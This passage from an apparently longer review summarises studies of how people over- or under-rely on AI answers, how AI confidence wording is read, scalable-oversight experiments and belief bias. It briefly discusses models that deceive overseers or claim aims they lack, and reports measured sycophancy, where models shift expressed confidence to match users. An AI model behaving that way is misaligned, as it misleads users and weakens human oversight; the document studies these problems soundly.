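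*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies check whether people do better with the AI than without it, instead of measuring overreliance and underreliance separately. When the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can pass this test by copying its answers. A harder test is whether a person with an AI does better than the AI alone.

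*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people could pass the harder test. Participants chatted with an early AI assistant while answering four-option questions. One set of questions came from the MMLU exams, and the other, QuALITY, asked about stories of roughly 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to look through. When the model answered alone, its accuracy depended on how the researchers prompted it.

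| Questions | People alone | Model alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57% | 57–66% | 75% |
| Long stories (QuALITY) | 49% | 59–67% | 77% |

These figures come from four people per task, each answering 100 questions with the model and 100 without. The researchers left out a fifth person in each group who had beaten the model unaided, because they wanted to study people who knew less than the model. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, so participants could learn which ways of using the model worked. People supervising an AI on problems without known answers would not get this feedback.

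With the model's help, participants' average confidence in their exam answers rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. They went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident, and their calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points. On the stories, their calibration error fell from 17 to 7 points. Participants without help were right about the stories 49% of the time but had an average confidence of only 38%, so people are not always overconfident when questions are hard.

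### Why people and model beat either alone

Bowman and colleagues thought that participants had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reexamined the transcripts and proposed a simpler explanation for the exam questions: people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

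A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the whole gain, even if participants never spotted a flaw in what the model wrote. A person who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options will get about 57% right, as the unaided participants did. If they instead take the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they will get 43% + 57% × 57%, or about 75%. The participants also got 75% with the model's help.

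The transcripts don't prove this explanation. Participants may have sent more messages about harder questions, in which case long conversations would be associated with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. The explanation also fails for the stories, where participants knew no answers in advance and message counts had no clear relation to accuracy. Participants still beat the model by ten points on the stories, perhaps because they could look for its claims in the text.

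For factual questions, though, the strategy will help less as models improve, because it raises accuracy only when the person knows the answer and the model gets it wrong. If the model is right 95% of the time, the gain cannot exceed five percentage points, and it disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person can.

### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

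Recchia and colleagues next chose questions that few people could answer from memory. Each of 192 participants in Britain answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated how likely each option was to be correct, questioned GPT-3.5 in a chat, and then gave a final estimate. The model's answers, recorded beforehand, were right for three of each participant's four questions. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time. The instructions suggested ways to catch its errors, such as restarting the chat and asking again.

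Participants were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it. If they had always adopted the model's recorded answers, they would have been right 75% of the time. An answer counted as right only if the participant gave it a credence above 50%, so anyone who stayed at exactly 50% was marked wrong, which could explain part of the gap between 71% and 75%.

Participants ended up right in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model's recorded answer was wrong. For their overall accuracy to be 71%, they must have been right in about 82% of the cases in which the model was right. So departing from the model gained them 72 correct answers and lost them about 100. By the rule above, people who judged this well when to depart from a model would improve on its accuracy only if it were right less than about 68% of the time.

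Participants contributed little to 20 of the 72 successes, in which the model gave the right answer during the chat after giving the wrong one earlier. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the answer from its replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions would not work against a model whose errors were consistent with each other, or one that was skilled at deception.

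Participants' credences also partly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. They moved towards the model's recorded answer by 1.51 in log-odds when it was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who began at 50% would move to 82% in the first case and 69% in the second. People therefore noticed something about the wrong answers, but usually not enough to reject them.

Half the participants also read two arguments by the model before the chat, one for each answer, as in a simple debate. These participants moved less towards the model's answer (1.07 against 1.60 in log-odds) and did better on questions the model got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the statistical test did not show that the arguments improved accuracy.

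Their Brier score was also worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. These scores appear to add the squared errors for both options, which makes them twice as large as on the scale used earlier. If so, someone who always gave the model's answer a 75% probability would score 0.375, almost the same as people who had read both arguments.

In this experiment the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, which helps explain how the arguments could improve people's verdicts on wrong answers but worsen their probabilities overall. Extra doubt lowers the squared error when the model is wrong and raises it when the model is right. If the model had been wrong more often, the arguments might have improved the Brier score too. Recchia and colleagues likewise warn that the difference may not reappear when the model is right less often.

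### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Participants in that experiment couldn't look anything up and spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. For a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain and paid them at least $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions, on much the same topics, over several weeks. Participants gave a credence, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second credence. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, before giving a final credence. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time, and participants again knew only that it was right most of the time.

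Half the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, that they could investigate to check its answer. The questions didn't help, as participants who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Experts thought that only 39% of the questions written for GPT-4's wrong answers would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

In both groups, participants' average confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they read it and rose again after they did research to check it. This happened even when the answer was wrong, though the rise was smaller than for right answers.

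Two biases could contribute to this. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for, and give more weight to, information that supports what one already believes. A person with automation bias might skip the research, while someone with confirmation bias might do it carefully but search mainly for facts that fit the AI's answer.

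However, it can be reasonable for a judge to become more confident after researching an answer. Suppose a judge is 75% confident that an answer is correct and knows that 20 minutes of research would expose one in five wrong answers. If the research finds no error, the odds that the answer is correct rise from 3:1 to 3.75:1, so the judge's confidence should rise from 75% to 79%. The judge should make this adjustment for every answer that survives the search, including those that are wrong.

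Participants' own explanations are better evidence of bias. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the shorter published version of the study, quotes several people who had become more confident in a wrong answer. One had found nothing that disputed the AI's answer and felt they could have put it at 100%. Another had struggled to understand a legal question and wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Failing to find a contradiction in an unfamiliar subject is weak evidence and cannot justify going from 75% to near certainty. But the researchers picked these comments as clear examples, so the comments don't show how common such reasoning was.

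Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, as often as those who had seen one, but their scores varied much more. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, while two others got only 50% and 58%. The main groups stayed close to GPT-4's 75%, as one would expect if most people mostly deferred to it. The comparison is only suggestive, because there were just ten people in the extra group and the researchers hadn't assigned them at random.

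People may benefit from researching a question before they see the AI's answer. If a person is right 73% of the time, an AI is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent, they would agree on about 62% of two-option questions. About 89% of those shared answers would be right. Where they disagreed, the AI would be right only 53% of the time. Comparing their answers would not raise accuracy above 75%, but it would help identify the answers that an expert should check. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because people and AI often find the same questions hard, and it would shrink further if the person saw the AI's answer first and searched for support.

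### People who trust themselves too much

Other experiments have found that people lose more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5%. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. As a result, they made the right choice about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed the AI. Richer displays of the advice made people follow it more often but didn't make them better at telling when it was wrong.

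Poor decisions about when to defer did less harm in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), where human teams played a question-answering game with two AIs. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct advice. They gave up a correct answer because of the AIs' advice 1.7% of the time, but this rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer. Agreement between two AIs is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes, which the teams had little way of knowing.

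*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives the most detailed account of why people rely too little on AI. The researchers asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. People had written the statements, and GPT-4o supplied only a probability that each was true, which the researchers had adjusted to be well calibrated. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate judgements.

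Participants were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time had they followed GPT-4o's figure. When the AI gave a statement a 50% probability of being true, participants were right 62% of the time, so their own efforts added something. But when it gave a more confident figure, below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated certain to be true than on those it rated at 50%.

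Agarwal and colleagues found that people deferred too little mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, rather than because they distrusted the AI. They estimated how much weight participants gave to the AI's figure and to their own information, and compared both with the ideal weights. Correcting people's overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points out of a possible 2.2, while correcting the weight on the AI's figure would have raised it by only 0.1. Of the statements participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true. An earlier study of radiologists found the reverse: the radiologists judged their own information fairly well but gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but distrust outside advice.

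These results are consistent with those of Steyvers and colleagues, whose participants knew little about the questions, read explanations supporting the AI's answers and trusted it too much. In the fact-checking experiment, people had done their own searches and saw only a number from the AI. In both cases people seem to have relied too much on whatever gave them reasons, but this is a guess because the experiments differ in so many other ways.

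As AI improves, people lose more accuracy by rejecting its advice. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues applied their estimates of human behaviour to GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which classified 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. They predict that people who saw its probabilities would classify 83.0% correctly. By the same calculation, people who saw GPT-4o's probabilities would do slightly better than GPT-4o alone, at 74.1% against 73.3%. The best policy for GPT-5.6 Sol would leave 13.9% of statements to people and the rest to the AI, but would raise accuracy only to 86.7%.

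This projection assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model as they did to one from GPT-4o in 2024, and it was not tested on new participants. The researchers checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database, so its real accuracy is probably higher than 86.4%.

Earlier research had similar results. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a person usually lowered accuracy when the AI was better, but the combination usually beat both when the person was better.

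### When deference is a mistake

If accuracy is all that matters, a person should overrule an AI only when their evidence against its answer outweighs its track record. When there are two possible answers, the evidence must favour the other answer by more than 3 to 1 if the AI is right 75% of the time, and by more than 19 to 1 if it is right 95% of the time. A vague sense that the answer is wrong is rarely strong enough, but working out a maths problem and getting a different result can be, as long as the person seldom makes mistakes.

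An AI's average accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose an AI is right on 98% of 900 routine questions and 68% of 100 unusual ones. It is right 95% of the time overall, and the judge in the example would do best to accept all its routine answers. But its accuracy on the unusual questions is just below 69%, the level below which that judge's doubts are worth acting on. A judge who knew which questions were unusual could accept the routine answers and still catch errors among the unusual ones, where errors are most common.

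Whether to defer also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. When the AI is right 95% of the time, an answer that the judge rates at 60% is still right 89% of the time. Rejecting it makes sense only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 8.4 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true of a drug dose but is unlikely to be true of a quiz answer. Often the judge can have the answer checked instead of rejecting it, and then the harm from a missed error only has to outweigh the effort of checking.

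Deference defeats the purpose when a person's job is to supervise the AI. Someone who accepts every answer may be highly accurate, but developers learn no more from their verdicts than they would by assuming that every answer was right. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether an oversight method does better than simple deference to the model. They also recommend comparing it with open consultancy, in which a model picks an answer and argues for it to the judge. They knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model as the adviser in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

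They also worry that people who trust an AI on one subject will trust it on another. An evaluator who has watched a powerful model answer hard questions correctly may be inclined to believe it when it claims to share its developers' aims. But correct answers about law or medicine show what the model knows about those subjects, and a model with different aims could have given the same answers.

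## How the confidence an AI expresses compares with the confidence people hear

To decide when to defer to an AI, people need to know which answers it is unsure of. They usually have to infer this from its wording, and several steps in this process can make the confidence they infer differ from the probability the model assigned to the answer.

In a made-up example, an AI's answers are right 55% of the time, but the model gives them an average probability of 70%. Its wording makes readers think it is 80% sure. After reading its explanations, the readers themselves put the chance that the answers are right at 88%.

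| Stage | Average | Error added |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 55% | |
| Model confidence | 70% | 15 points |
| Confidence that readers perceive | 80% | 10 points |
| Readers' own credence | 88% | 8 points |

The readers are 33 points too confident. The model's overconfidence accounts for 15 of these and the wording for 10. The readers add the other 8 themselves, perhaps because the explanations were long or because they have heard that the AI is usually right. If the wording matched the model's confidence exactly, the readers would still be 23 points too confident. If the model phrases every answer in the same assured way, improving its calibration might not help readers at all, because they can't tell that its probabilities have changed.

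Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a claim has a 55% chance of being true, but the model's confidence is only 45%. If its wording sounds 60% sure and wary readers take off 5 points, they end up at the correct 55%. If a developer then changed the wording to match the model's 45% confidence, the readers' confidence would fall to 40%.

### How people read words such as "likely"

Psychologists have been asking people since at least the 1960s what probabilities they attach to phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain". *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these studies into a table of 115 words and phrases, with an average of 336 ratings each. On average, people took "almost certain" to mean 92%, "very likely" 85%, "likely" 66% and "I think" 63%. Earlier research suggests that people average such phrases when a statement contains more than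 one, so "I think it is very likely" would mean about 74%.

Small differences between phrases may not mean much. "Absolutely certain" has the same average as "almost certain", and "sure", at 83%, comes slightly below "very likely". The original studies used different methods, including direct estimates, ranges and rating scales, and Duan and colleagues had to convert the responses into probabilities.

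An average also hides how much readers disagree. Readers' interpretations of "likely" could average 66% because everyone reads it as about 66%, or because half read it as 51% and half as 81%. In the second case, an AI that used the word only for claims with a 66% chance of being true would match the average interpretation, but every reader would misjudge that chance by 15 points.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 Americans to imagine an AI agent that answered questions about the capitals of obscure countries. Participants saw each question and only the beginning of the agent's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the reply began with an expression of certainty, and chose to look it up about 90% of the time when it began with an expression of doubt.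 They disagreed about whether to rely on replies that began with phrases between certainty and doubt.

Participants also relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is", nearly 90% of the time. A model that expresses no doubt can therefore sound certain without using any word for certainty.

### How models use the same words

Zhou and colleagues tested nine models in 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, and found that they usually answered in plain statements. When asked ordinary exam questions with no request to express confidence, the models used a phrase of certainty or doubt in at most 5% of answers. When prompts encouraged such phrases, most models expressed certainty more often than doubt. Answers with a phrase of certainty were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for answers with a phrase of doubt. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. The phrases therefore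 carried some information, but a reader who relied on nearly every answer with a phrase of certainty would have been wrong almost half the time.

Duan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, a model from 2024, used phrases of uncertainty the way people do. They prompted it to include these phrases in its answers and recorded which answers were right. They then chose scores for the phrases that best predicted whether an answer was right. Because some phrases were rare, they used a smoothing rule to keep the scores of similar phrases close together.

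| Phrase | People's average reading | Score fitted to GPT-4o's science answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 0.68 |
| Confident | 90% | 0.84 |
| Very likely | 85% | 0.36 |
| Likely | 66% | 0.00 |
| I think | 63% | 0.71 |

A table by Duan and colleagues shows that GPT-4o's phrases for confidence come in a different order from people's. People hear more confidence in "very likely" than in "I think", but "I think" was the better sign that GPT-4o was right. Duan and colleagues also treat the table's scores as probabilities and conclude that GPT-4o's "very likely" conveys much less confidence than a person's. The table may not support that conclusion, because the scores seem to be ranks, which show only the order of the phrases. All eleven scores that they print for GPT-4o are multiples of 1/31, running from exactly 0 to exactly 1. Read as probabilities, the scores would also mean that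 GPT-4o's "likely" answers to science questions were never right.

This difference in order can mislead readers. On a set of school maths problems, Duan and colleagues scored GPT-4o's answers by what people usually take the phrases to mean, and got an AUC of 0.41, which is below chance. A reader who interpreted the phrases this way would have been slightly more confident in the wrong answers than in the right ones. Refitting the scores to GPT-4o raised the AUC to only about 0.6, so even learning how the model used each phrase would not have helped a reader much.

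Newer models have a similar problem. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They allowed each model to use phrases like "perhaps" in its own way, as long as it did so consistently. To measure how sure a model was of a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. They averaged this figure over all the sentences in which the model used a given phrase.

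The phrases had very similar average confidence levels. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation between phrases was typically 8% of their mean, so if the mean was 80%, most phrases would lie within about 6 points of it. For GPT-5, the standard deviation was typically 16% of the mean. The meaning of a phrase also shifted between subjects. Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average on one set of questions to predict GPT-5's confidence on other questions. The predictions were off by an average of 11 points on new questions from the same set and 26 points on questions from a different set.

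Most models kept their phrases in roughly the same order across subjects, but this depended largely on counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the orders in different subjects was 0.88 with unhedged sentences and 0.27 without them. Whether a model hedges therefore seems to be more informative than whether it chooses "perhaps" or "probably". Readers who take a plain statement as a sign of confidence may be right that the model is confident, but the answer can still be wrong, since a model can make the same mistake every time it is asked.

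*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results for confidence expressed in words. The study tested 80 models on hard exam questions and compared three measures of confidence: a number the model gave for its own uncertainty, an estimate from token probabilities, and the amount of hedging in the answer, as scored by another AI. Hedging was generally the best calibrated of the three and the best at separating right answers from wrong ones.

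This can be true even if models choose their hedges crudely, because the alternatives were weak. The token measure averaged over every word of the response, so it partly reflected how predictable the prose was. The probability of the answer letter alone, which Steyvers and colleagues used, might have worked better. Some small models' discrimination scores were also inflated. These models often failed to follow the instructions, and the AI scorer tended to rate such responses as uncertain. Many of those responses were also wrong, so the low ratings looked like good discrimination. Because an AI did the scoring, the study doesn't show that people would have drawn the same information from the hedges.

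Tao and colleagues found that more accurate models were not always better at expressing uncertainty. GPT-4.1 was accurate but poorly calibrated, while a less accurate Qwen3 model gave reliable estimates of its confidence. Models that reasoned at length before answering made over 20% fewer highly overconfident predictions.

The confidence a model expresses can also depend on whether the user seems to believe the claim. For *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, some from users who seemed to believe the claim and some from users who seemed to doubt it. The prompts contained no new evidence, so the user's attitude should have made no difference. AI judges estimated how much confidence each prompt and reply expressed, and their estimates for the replies correlated at 0.77 with people's estimates.

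A score of 0 means the reply's confidence does not depend on the user's, and a score of 100 means it moves as far as the user's does, measured in log-odds. In August 2026, the scores of leading models in conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. If GLM-5.2 would sound 50% sure of a claim to a neutral user, then at its score it would sound about 60% sure to a user who seemed 80% sure and about 40% sure to one who seemed 20% sure. Each user would hear some support for their existing view and might count it as independent evidence.

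Scores were higher when users asked for a task that took the claim for granted, even though Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered to the user. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19, and the highest score among the leading models was 70. At 70, the two users in the example would hear roughly 73% and 27%.

### What hedging does to readers

In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, each of three models had to sound "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of the same answers. With all three models, the wording strongly affected how likely participants thought the answers were to be correct. They gave clearly higher probabilities after "somewhat sure" explanations than after "not sure" ones, and higher still after "sure" ones.

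The instructions sometimes changed the content of an answer as well as its tone. For example, a model told to sound unsure that two joined carts share a velocity added that the carts might have different velocities before and after the collision. Some of the effect may therefore come from these added reasons for doubt. But the experiment also included sentences that gave no reasons, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]".

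Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They matched "not sure" to model probabilities below a lower cut-off, "sure" to those above a higher one, and "somewhat sure" to the rest. They kept only the judgements in which a participant had happened to see the matching wording. In these judgements, people's confidence in the answers was much closer to the model's in calibration and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. People's calibration error was still generally larger than the model's.

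Nobody in this experiment used an AI whose wording reliably matched its confidence. Each participant saw both matching and mismatched explanations, and the researchers selected the matching ones afterwards. This is a fair way to estimate people's first reactions, because the wording did not depend on the question. But it can't show how people would respond after learning that "not sure" was a reliable warning, though they might pay it more attention.

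Zhou and colleagues found that people learn when to rely on an AI's expressions of confidence. In a second part of their study, participants played 50 rounds with an AI called Marvin. In each round, they saw its full answer, chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up, and then found out whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and got nothing for looking it up. For one group of 25, Marvin expressed certainty only when it was right and doubt only when it was wrong. This group relied on 94% of the certain answers and 7% of the doubtful ones in the early rounds, and on 99% and 1% after about 20 rounds.

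For another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with certainty during the first 20 rounds. Participants relied on such answers 73% of the time. In the remaining 30 rounds Marvin's wording was perfectly reliable again, but they made the right choice only 86% of the time. A third group, which saw five right answers worded with doubt, made the right choice 98% of the time in the later rounds. Early overconfidence seems to harm people's later choices more than early underconfidence does, though the groups were small and the researchers had removed the worst-performing fifth of participants to exclude people who weren't trying.

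In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence helped participants judge how likely the AI's answers were to be correct, but did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. Participants could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they had only their own knowledge and the AI's text to work from, and they didn't know enough to find a better answer.

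Warnings are more useful to people who can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, with links. Half of these answers were right. For some participants, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". For others, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

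| What participants saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 74% | 78% | 65% |
| AI answers without hedges | 64% | 89% | 33% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 68% | 89% | 40% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 73% | 90% | 48% |

These figures are statistical estimates that allow for differences between people and between questions, so the overall figure is not a simple average of the other two. First-person hedges produced a statistically significant increase in overall accuracy, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could have been due to chance. Participants more often reported searching the internet themselves when an answer began with a first-person hedge (34% against 23%). People who saw hedges still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

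The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right. It could help only by making people more careful, which improved accuracy overall because half the AI's answers were wrong. In the group that saw impersonal hedges, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 12 points when the AI was right. These figures imply that random impersonal hedges would lower accuracy overall if the AI were right more than about 57% of the time. For first-person hedges, the threshold is roughly 70%. The estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that adding a stock warning to every answer from an accurate AI would do more harm than good. To help, hedges would have to appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong.

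People in the first-person group were also warier of answers without a hedge. When such an answer was wrong, they judged it correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% for people who never saw a hedge. They were also less willing to use the system again, at 2.91 out of 5 instead of 3.25. A company that wants people to come back therefore has a reason to avoid first-person hedges, even though they protected people best.

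The hedges had much less effect in Kim and colleagues' experiment than in the game with Marvin. Participants still agreed with over 70% of the hedged answers, while those in the first part of the Marvin study chose to look up about 90% of the doubtful ones. But the Marvin participants saw only the opening phrase, and a hedge probably has less effect when a full answer with reasons and sources follows it.

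### Training models to convey their confidence

Besides asking a model to hedge, developers can train it on how readers respond. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) used a second AI in place of the reader. The first model, the speaker, wrote ten responses to each of a large set of trivia questions, and a program checked each answer against the known one. The researchers then removed the answer from each response so that the second model, the listener, had to rely on tone, detail and expressions of confidence instead of its own knowledge. The listener read each response and gave a probability that it would accept the answer.

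They counted a response as accepted if the listener's probability was above 66%, which was the median, and ranked the possible outcomes as follows:

right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right but rejected > wrong but accepted

They used this ranking to make about 14,000 pairs of responses, each with a better and a worse response to the same question. They then trained the speaker with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the better response in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. This rewarded the model for sounding convincing when it was right and unconvincing when it was wrong, whereas training on acceptance alone would have rewarded it for always sounding convincing.

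The ranking places an accepted error below a rejected right answer but doesn't specify how much worse it is. If it were twice as bad, the model would do best to sound convincing only when its answer had more than a two-thirds chance of being right. The ranking also doesn't favor making an answer with a 95% chance of being right sound different from one with a 75% chance, if the listener would accept both.

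With the simulated listener, the training raised the AUC by an average of 21 points across three models. It also beat training on correctness alone by 13 points, so the gain did not come only from teaching the models to prefer right answers. The researchers then tested the smallest model with five people, who accepted or rejected its answers to 100 questions. They left out questions people already knew the answer to.

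| Answers | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 31 of 37 | 30 of 37 |
| Wrong | 32 of 42 | 17 of 41 |

After training, people accepted 41% of the model's wrong answers, down from 76%, and accepted right answers almost as often as before. Five people are too few to show how most readers would respond, and these five thought they were judging a teammate in a trivia game. Some of the improvement may have come from the model answering fewer questions. In the tests with the simulated listener, this model gave no answer to 25% of questions after training, compared with under 1% before.

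Admitting ignorance is useful when a model does it on questions it would otherwise get wrong. The trained model tended to do this, as the untrained model was much less accurate on the questions that the trained one declined. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues included no examples of declining in the training data, so the model seems to have generalized from what it learned about sounding unsure. The training also made the model less polite. It gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." when it correctly answered, with 100% confidence, a question about the month of the attack.

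In practice, AI answers often run to several paragraphs and make many claims, and readers may use them to answer questions that the text does not address directly. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to write text from which readers can make well-calibrated forecasts, which are probabilities for the possible answers to related questions. Collecting human forecasts throughout training would have cost too much, so the researchers trained the model with simulated forecasts and tested it on people afterwards.

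Rewarding a model for the accuracy of readers' forecasts can teach it finer distinctions than rewarding it when readers accept good answers and reject bad ones. Suppose the reward is the log score from the first section and a claim has a 70% chance of being true. Wording that leads the reader to a forecast of 70% earns an average of −0.88, compared with −1.35 for wording that leads to 95% and −1 for wording so vague that the reader stays at 50%. The model therefore does best when its wording brings the reader to the true probability.

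Band and colleagues found that their training improved the calibration of people's forecasts. Accuracy was similar to or better than that of models trained only to be factual. In automated tests, the improvement also held for scientific questions and short biographies, which were not part of the training.

Both methods depend on a simulated reader, so a model could learn cues that work on the simulation but not on people. Tests on people suggest this was not a serious problem for trivia and similar questions. Both methods also need questions with known answers, since the reward depends on what is true. For questions that nobody can check, developers would have to hope that a model still words its answers honestly outside the subjects it was trained on.

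### Numbers or words

It is unclear whether readers would form more accurate credences from a number or a phrase. A number seems to avoid most of the problems described above, since 70% means the same to everybody and in every subject. Kim and colleagues also cite an experiment in which displaying an AI's numerical confidence improved people's performance. However, they note that people, including experts, often misinterpret numerical probabilities, and that many find words more intuitive. Their own study did not include numbers, and neither they nor Steyvers and colleagues compared a number with a phrase for the same answers.

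A numerical confidence level can also be inaccurate. In the example at the start of this section, printing "70%" beside each answer might remove the 10 points that the wording adds, but the answers would still be right only 55% of the time. Readers might also trust the figure more because it looks exact. If it comes from asking the model how sure it is, it may be worse than the hedges, as Tao and colleagues found. Readers can still misjudge claims when the number is well calibrated. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues saw such numbers and still gave too much weight to their own findings.

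Developers can choose the phrase that expresses confidence instead of leaving it to the model. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a rule that takes the probability from the model's tokens, then asks for an explanation in words that match it, which requires running the model twice. A developer could correct that probability using past results, choose from three or four phrases that most people interpret similarly, and print the number next to the phrase for readers who want it.

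## Judging arguments, explanations and proofs

People who see only a figure for an AI's confidence have to take it on trust. If the AI also gives reasons, people can examine them. But judging an argument is a different task from judging an answer, because a conclusion can be true even when the reasoning for it is bad, or false even when the logic is flawless.

### Truth, validity and soundness

An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, so that the conclusion would have to be true if the premises were. A valid argument whose premises are all true is sound. An AI might write any of these made-up arguments about metals:

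| Argument | Valid? | Premises all true? | Conclusion true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All metals conduct electricity. Copper is a metal. So copper conducts electricity. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All metals sink in water. Iron is a metal. So iron sinks in water. | Yes | No | Yes |
| All metals sink in water. Sodium is a metal. So sodium sinks in water. | Yes | No | No |
| All metals conduct electricity. Copper conducts electricity. So copper is a metal. | No | Yes | Yes |
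| All metals conduct electricity. Graphite conducts electricity. So graphite is a metal. | No | Yes | No |

Only the argument that copper conducts electricity is sound. Not all metals sink, since sodium is light enough to float. A judge who knows this should reject the argument about iron but not its conclusion. The argument gives them no reason to believe that iron sinks, so they should be as confident that it does as they were before reading the argument.

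The argument that copper is a metal is harder to fault, because its premises and conclusion are all true. A judge can expose the flaw by replacing copper with graphite, which also conducts electricity but isn't a metal. Still, conducting electricity is some evidence that a material is a metal, since most other materials conduct poorly. Many arguments in medicine, law and history also have premises that make the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it, and the judge has to decide how much more likely.

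Judges are seldom certain of an argument's premises. If the argument is valid, the chance that its conclusion is false cannot exceed the sum of the chances that each premise is false. A judge who is 95% sure that all metals sink and 99% sure that sodium is a metal should therefore be at least 94% sure that sodium sinks. If they can't believe that, they should become less sure of a premise. This guarantee gets weaker as the number of uncertain premises grows. With ten premises that are each 95% likely to be true, the conclusion could be only 50% likely.

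### Belief bias

People tend to call an argument valid when they find its conclusion believable, which psychologists call belief bias. Evans, Barston and Pollard demonstrated it in 1983 by asking people whether conclusions followed from pairs of premises. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give the shares of arguments that participants in one of these experiments called valid:

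| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

Two of the arguments had the same premises: no addictive things are cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap. The first argument's conclusion, that some cigarettes are not addictive, follows from these premises, but people accepted valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions like this one less than half the time. The second argument's conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, doesn't follow, because the premises could still be true if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. People accepted 92% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions like this one.

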